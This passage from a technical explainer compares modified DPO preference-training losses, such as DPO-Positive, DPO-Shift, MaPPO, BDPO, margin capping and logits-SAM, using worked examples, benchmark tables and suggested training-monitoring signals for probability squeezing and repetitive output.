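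$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r^+ - r^- - \lambda\max(0,\,-r^+)\big)\big]$$

When the penalty applies, the upward push on the preferred response is $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. In the 100-epoch run, DPO-Positive made the preferred response more likely and kept the model near the reference. It did less well in a toy test with four prompts and four possible answers to each, where it mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answers and, for one prompt, hardly changed the probability of the preferred answer.

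Neither method removes the downward push. After the two responses diverge, a stronger upward push can offset squeezing only if the contexts are similar. In the earlier calculation with two contexts whose embeddings have dot product $c$, the upward push must be $1/c$ times as strong as the downward one to cancel the softmax term. It must be twice as strong at $c = 0.5$, and no strength is enough at $c = 0$. SFT can also concentrate predictions by itself, so a large $\alpha$ could replace one source of concentration with another.

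Both methods reuse log-probabilities that DPO already computes, so the main cost is tuning one more coefficient.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's term by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r^+ - f\,r^-\big)\big]$$

The gradient example from earlier shows the effect. The preferred and rejected gradients have squared lengths of 4 and 9, and their dot product is 5:

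| Update | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Downward push at 75% | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| Downward push at 50% | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Upward push doubled | +3 | +1 | +2 |

With the downward push on the rejected response at 75% of its original strength, the preferred response gains probability and the rejected one loses it, as intended. At 50%, both gain. Doubling the upward push moves the model in the same direction as halving the downward push, but twice as far. DPO-Positive with $\lambda = 1$ and DPO-Shift with $f = 0.5$ therefore push the model in the same direction whenever the DPO-Positive penalty applies.

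Yang and colleagues prove a trade-off for a single step. Compared with DPO, a smaller $f$ raises the probability of the preferred response when the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses have a positive dot product, but it reduces the growth of the margin when that dot product is smaller than the squared length of the rejected gradient. On UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3 8B after SFT, the first condition held for 71.4% of pairs and the second for 81.7%.

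The inequality that holds for 81.7% of pairs also determines whether a plain DPO step on a pair lowers the probability of its rejected response. In the remaining 18% or so, such a step would raise it.

They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1, which in their experiments raised the preferred response's probability while slightly reducing reward accuracy. They also report better results than DPO in a win-rate comparison and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions scored by a judge model. The method adds almost no computation, but the trainer has to choose $f$ or a schedule for it.

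One UltraFeedback pair has "Female." as both the preferred and the rejected answer. DPO's upward push on the preferred answer and downward push on the rejected one cancel, so the pair has no effect on training. DPO-Shift leaves a small net upward push, so the pair acts as a weak SFT example.

#### A different weight for each pair

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, use the same formula but set $f$ separately for each pair, as the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their example is a question about how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. Both answers are correct and score 0.95 and 0.91, so the downward push has only 4% of its usual strength. The log-probabilities were:

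| Answer | Before preference training | After DPO | After MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −14.3 | −121.5 | −10.4 |
| Rejected | −43.4 | −443.2 | −321.1 |
| Difference | 29.1 | 321.7 | 310.7 |

MaPPO kept the log-probability of the preferred answer from collapsing, but that of the rejected answer still fell by 278, even though the rejected answer was correct. This pair's own loss term pushed the rejected answer down only weakly, so most of the fall probably came from training on other pairs. Reducing the weight of one pair does not prevent updates from the rest of the dataset from lowering the probability of its rejected response.

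On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges responses to instructions, MaPPO raised the win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 18.24% to 30.56%. The gain for the smallest Qwen model was only 0.64 points. Lan and colleagues say the method needs no extra computation, which is true of their setup because they already used a reward model to choose the best and worst of eight samples from the initial model. Someone using a dataset of human labels would have to score every response first. Their offline pairs were on-policy at the start of training, so the results don't show how well MaPPO handles responses from other sources.

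The closest thing to evidence about degeneration is a set of outputs in Lan's (2026) dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*. On the example prompt, the model degenerates and becomes verbose after standard preference training but still gives good answers after MaPPO. The comparison covers only one prompt, and verbose text is not necessarily repetitive.

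The reward gap is also an imperfect weight for limiting squeezing, because a terrible answer from another model gets nearly the full downward push even if the model in training already assigns it an extremely low probability. CW-DPO instead bases its weight on how likely the rejected response is.

#### Letting the push fade

Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture:

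$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The mixture multiplies the downward push on the rejected response by $\lambda\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{mix}}$, evaluated at that response. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 once the rejected response is 100 times less likely than under the reference model. A 100-fold drop is 4.6 in log-probability, which is small for a whole response. After that, BDPO can reduce the loss on the pair almost entirely by making the preferred response more likely.

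Cho and colleagues also prove that the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, but the proof covers only a single pair whose loss never increases. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the guarantee may fail for that pair.

The stated reason for BDPO's mixture is that DPO's gradient grows without limit as the rejected probability approaches zero. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but training acts through the logits, where the push on a single token stays finite. The better argument for BDPO is that it mostly stops pushing the rejected response down once that response has become unlikely. Beyond that point, most of the probability moved by further pushing would come from other outputs.

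Their benchmark scores, with one training run per setting, were:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K contains school math problems. BDPO scored highest each time, but IFEval has only 541 prompts, so each IFEval score has a standard error of roughly 2 points. BDPO adds almost no computation because it uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO.

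### Capping the margin

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, stop training on a pair once its reward margin is large enough. Their loss, BDM-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\min(m,\,M_{\max})\big)\big], \qquad M_{\max} = M_0\exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\log V}\right)$$

where $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction and $V$ is the vocabulary size. With their settings, $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and 1.4 when it is completely unsure. Above the cap, the pair contributes no gradient.

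A cap of 3.8 has little effect because DPO's own weighting has already reduced the update to about 4% of its initial size by then. The cap of 1.4 has more effect because it removes updates that would still be 40% of their initial size.

The choice of $\beta$ also affects how strict the cap is. To reach a reward margin of 3.8, the two log-probabilities must separate by 19 when $\beta$ is 0.20 but by 76 when it is 0.05. Keeping the same limit on the log-probabilities at a lower $\beta$ therefore requires lowering $M_0$ in proportion.

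Huang and colleagues tested the method on 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Epochs | DPO: accuracy | DPO: confident errors | BDM-DPO: accuracy | BDM-DPO: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 |
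| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

At epoch 8, the cap reduced confident errors by 35.3%. But one epoch of ordinary DPO matched the accuracy of eight epochs with the cap and made only 71 more confident errors. For this model, stopping early gives most of the benefit without a new loss. Expected calibration error rose from 0.282 to 0.410 under DPO and from 0.279 to 0.363 with the cap.

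The DPO columns show a model becoming more confident in wrong answers as preference training continues. Qwen3-8B, however, showed no runaway growth in the gap between its top two logits, and the cap made almost no difference there. The results cover factual errors and reasoning benchmarks, and short factual answers give a model little opportunity to loop. The method needs values for $M_0$ and $\gamma$ and the reference model's entropy, which can be calculated from predictions DPO already computes.

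### How the losses score the two example runs

Earlier, runs A and B had the same DPO loss even though run A raised the preferred response's log-probability by 40 and run B lowered it by 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the modified losses give:

| Loss | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha = 1$ | 140.693 | 100.018 | 150.018 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.049 |
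| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.75$ | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| BDPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.018 | 1.263 |
| BDM-DPO, cap of 3.8 | 0.693 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Only DPO+NLL and BDPO score run B as worse than no training. DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift score run A higher than run B, but still score run B as a large improvement over no training. The margin cap doesn't separate the runs because it limits how far training goes without affecting which response's probability changes.

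All of these losses depend only on the labelled responses, so none of them directly measures what happens to the rest of the model's outputs, including the argmax sequence.

### Changing the optimiser step

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) leaves the loss alone and changes where the optimiser computes the gradient. Before each update, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original parameters. Luo and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR 2026 conference, make this move only in the output layer:

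$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{logits-SAM}}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\|\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\|},\;\theta\right)$$

Here $W$ is the output layer, $\theta$ is the rest of the network and $\rho$ is the distance.

Their curvature argument follows the residual (the predicted probabilities minus the target), which they split into components along directions in which the loss has different curvatures. For a direction with curvature $\kappa$, one step changes the component $e$ to approximately

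$$e' = \big(1 - \eta\mu\,[\kappa + \tilde\rho\,\kappa^2]\big)\,e$$

where $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled $\rho$. They represent a downward push as a step with negative $\eta$, which produces the growth in sharp directions described earlier. If $\rho$ is also negative, the $\kappa^2$ term slows this growth, with the strongest effect in the sharpest directions. Real DPO code puts the minus sign in the loss instead of the learning rate, so a single positive $\rho$ works for both responses.

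When the loss pushes a rejected token down, SAM computes the gradient at a nearby point with a higher loss, where the rejected token is more likely and the leading token is less likely. The leading token's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so this gradient raises it less. In the five-label example, pushing E down raised A's probability from 0.70 to 0.805 without SAM, but only to 0.790 if SAM first moves the logits by half their gradient.

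Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. They tracked the log-probability of the model's most confident response, which matters most for squeezing, along with those of the preferred and rejected responses. SAM raised the log-probability of the preferred response, slowed the decrease for the rejected one and stopped the increase for the most confident one.

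With logits-SAM, Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the SFT model rose from 70.52% to 72.28% on Anthropic-HH and from 84.21% to 89.58% on TL;DR. Training took 2–3% longer. The distance $\rho$ needs tuning, because $\rho = 10^{-2}$ gave lower win rates than plain DPO on both datasets.

These win rates may have little to do with squeezing. The best setting was $\rho = 10^{-4}$, and the perturbation can't move any logit by more than $\rho$ times the length of the feature vector. If that length were 100, the limit would be 0.01, compared with a move of 0.35 for A's logit in the example. When a push on an unlikely token causes growth, the correction would then slow that growth by less than 1%, according to the paper's formula. Small corrections add up over a run, but the growth they are meant to correct also adds up.

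They also repeated the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-IT. The refusal rate on training prompts was 80.5% before training, 77.0% after DPO and 81.4% with logits-SAM. This was a milder test than the original, in which DPO reduced the rate to 54.8%.

### When a higher likelihood stops helping

Several of these remedies assume that the preferred response should become more likely. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using two Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six values of each loss's main parameter. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' replies to 433 prompts with those of other models.

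Neither a higher likelihood for the preferred responses nor a larger margin reliably gave better replies. DPO and IPO runs with very large margins often got worse after about 1,000 steps. IPO aims for a finite margin, so a finite target doesn't prevent the decline by itself. The trainer also has to choose a suitable value for it.

Shi and colleagues found that models that assigned a higher likelihood to preferred responses recalled facts better, while those that assigned a slightly lower likelihood produced more diverse outputs and replied better to new prompts. A modest fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore not a failure in itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which examined the same broad problem through KL divergence, reports consistent over-optimisation for the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses in models with 1 billion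 to 6.9 billion parameters.

To recognise when the fall has gone too far, Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens:

- **Falling entropy among the ten.** While the preferred response's probability falls and this entropy rises, the preferred tokens are losing their lead but remain competitive. If the entropy then turns down, other tokens have taken over.
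- **Falling total probability of the ten.** Probability is leaking to the thousands of unlikely tokens below them, which can produce random words or sudden switches of language.

Squeezing should cause the drop in entropy. In the five-label example, three pushes on E reduce entropy from 1.29 to 0.34 bits. But entropy also falls when a model becomes confident in the preferred token, so a drop is a warning sign only if the preferred response is also losing probability. A falling total indicates the opposite problem, a flattening distribution.

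In their experiments, both signs accompanied declining performance under several kinds of regularisation. They tested one family of models, measured performance with a reward model, and did not test whether either sign predicts loops. They did count distinct n-grams (sequences of $n$ tokens) across the replies to different prompts, but this measures whether replies resemble each other. A model could open every reply with the same sentence and score badly without ever looping.

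### What to record besides the margin

The loss already uses the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so recording them separately requires no extra computation. Logging the two rewards separately works just as well. Because the reference model is fixed, a preferred reward below zero means that the response has become less likely than it was at the start of training. Recording these values on held-out pairs also helps, as does recording them per token as well as in total, since long responses dominate a total.

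The argmax sequence's log-probability can be computed from just the largest probability at each position, which the same forward pass provides. Ren and Sutherland used prefixes of the preferred response. Prefixes of the rejected response would be worth adding, because the loss directly lowers that response's probability and the theory most clearly predicts sharper distributions there.

Entropy and the total probability of the top ten tokens can be computed from the same predictions. Recording them on the model's own samples as well would show whether the change also occurs during generation. Averages should exclude text after a loop begins, because repetition itself makes the model more confident.

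Measuring repetition requires sampling replies from the model, which takes extra compute. A trainer can keep a fixed set of prompts, sample replies at the temperature intended for deployment, and calculate the share of 4-grams in each reply that repeat an earlier one. For example, a 40-token reply that consists of one ten-token phrase written four times has 37 4-grams. Only 10 are distinct, so the other 27 are repeats and the repetition rate is 73%.

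If one reply in 100 loops this badly, the average rate rises by only 0.7 points, so the share of replies above a threshold is a better way to detect rare loops. They are also easy to miss with too few prompts. If 1% of replies loop, a sample of 200 replies will contain no loops 13% of the time. The truncation rate described earlier is also worth recording.

### Reading the signals together

The table assumes that the margin is growing in every row:

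| Preferred | Rejected | Token predictions | Repetition in samples | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Little change | Flat | Training is doing what the labels ask |
| Up | Up | Any | Flat | The model has become more likely to write both; test for harmful replies if the rejected responses are unsafe |
| Down | Down | Little change | Flat | Likelihood displacement without clear concentration; judge the replies themselves |
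| Down | Down | Argmax sequence up, entropy down | Flat | Consistent with squeezing; sample more replies and consider stopping |
| Down | Down | Argmax sequence up, entropy down | Up | Concentration and degeneration together; return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Any | Any | Entropy up, top-ten total down | Flat | Predictions are flattening; look for stray words and language switches |
| Any | Any | Little change before loops begin | Up | Squeezing is a less likely cause; check the end-of-response token and the training pairs |

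In three rows, the margin grows while the log-probabilities of both responses fall, so those two log-probabilities can't distinguish between the rows. The fifth row still doesn't prove that concentration caused the loops, because a high learning rate could cause both.

These signals have no established thresholds, so the SFT model's values on the same prompts are the natural baseline. Trainers should also check the repetition rate separately from the benchmark score when they choose a checkpoint. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, choosing by the content scores alone would have favoured the more repetitive model.
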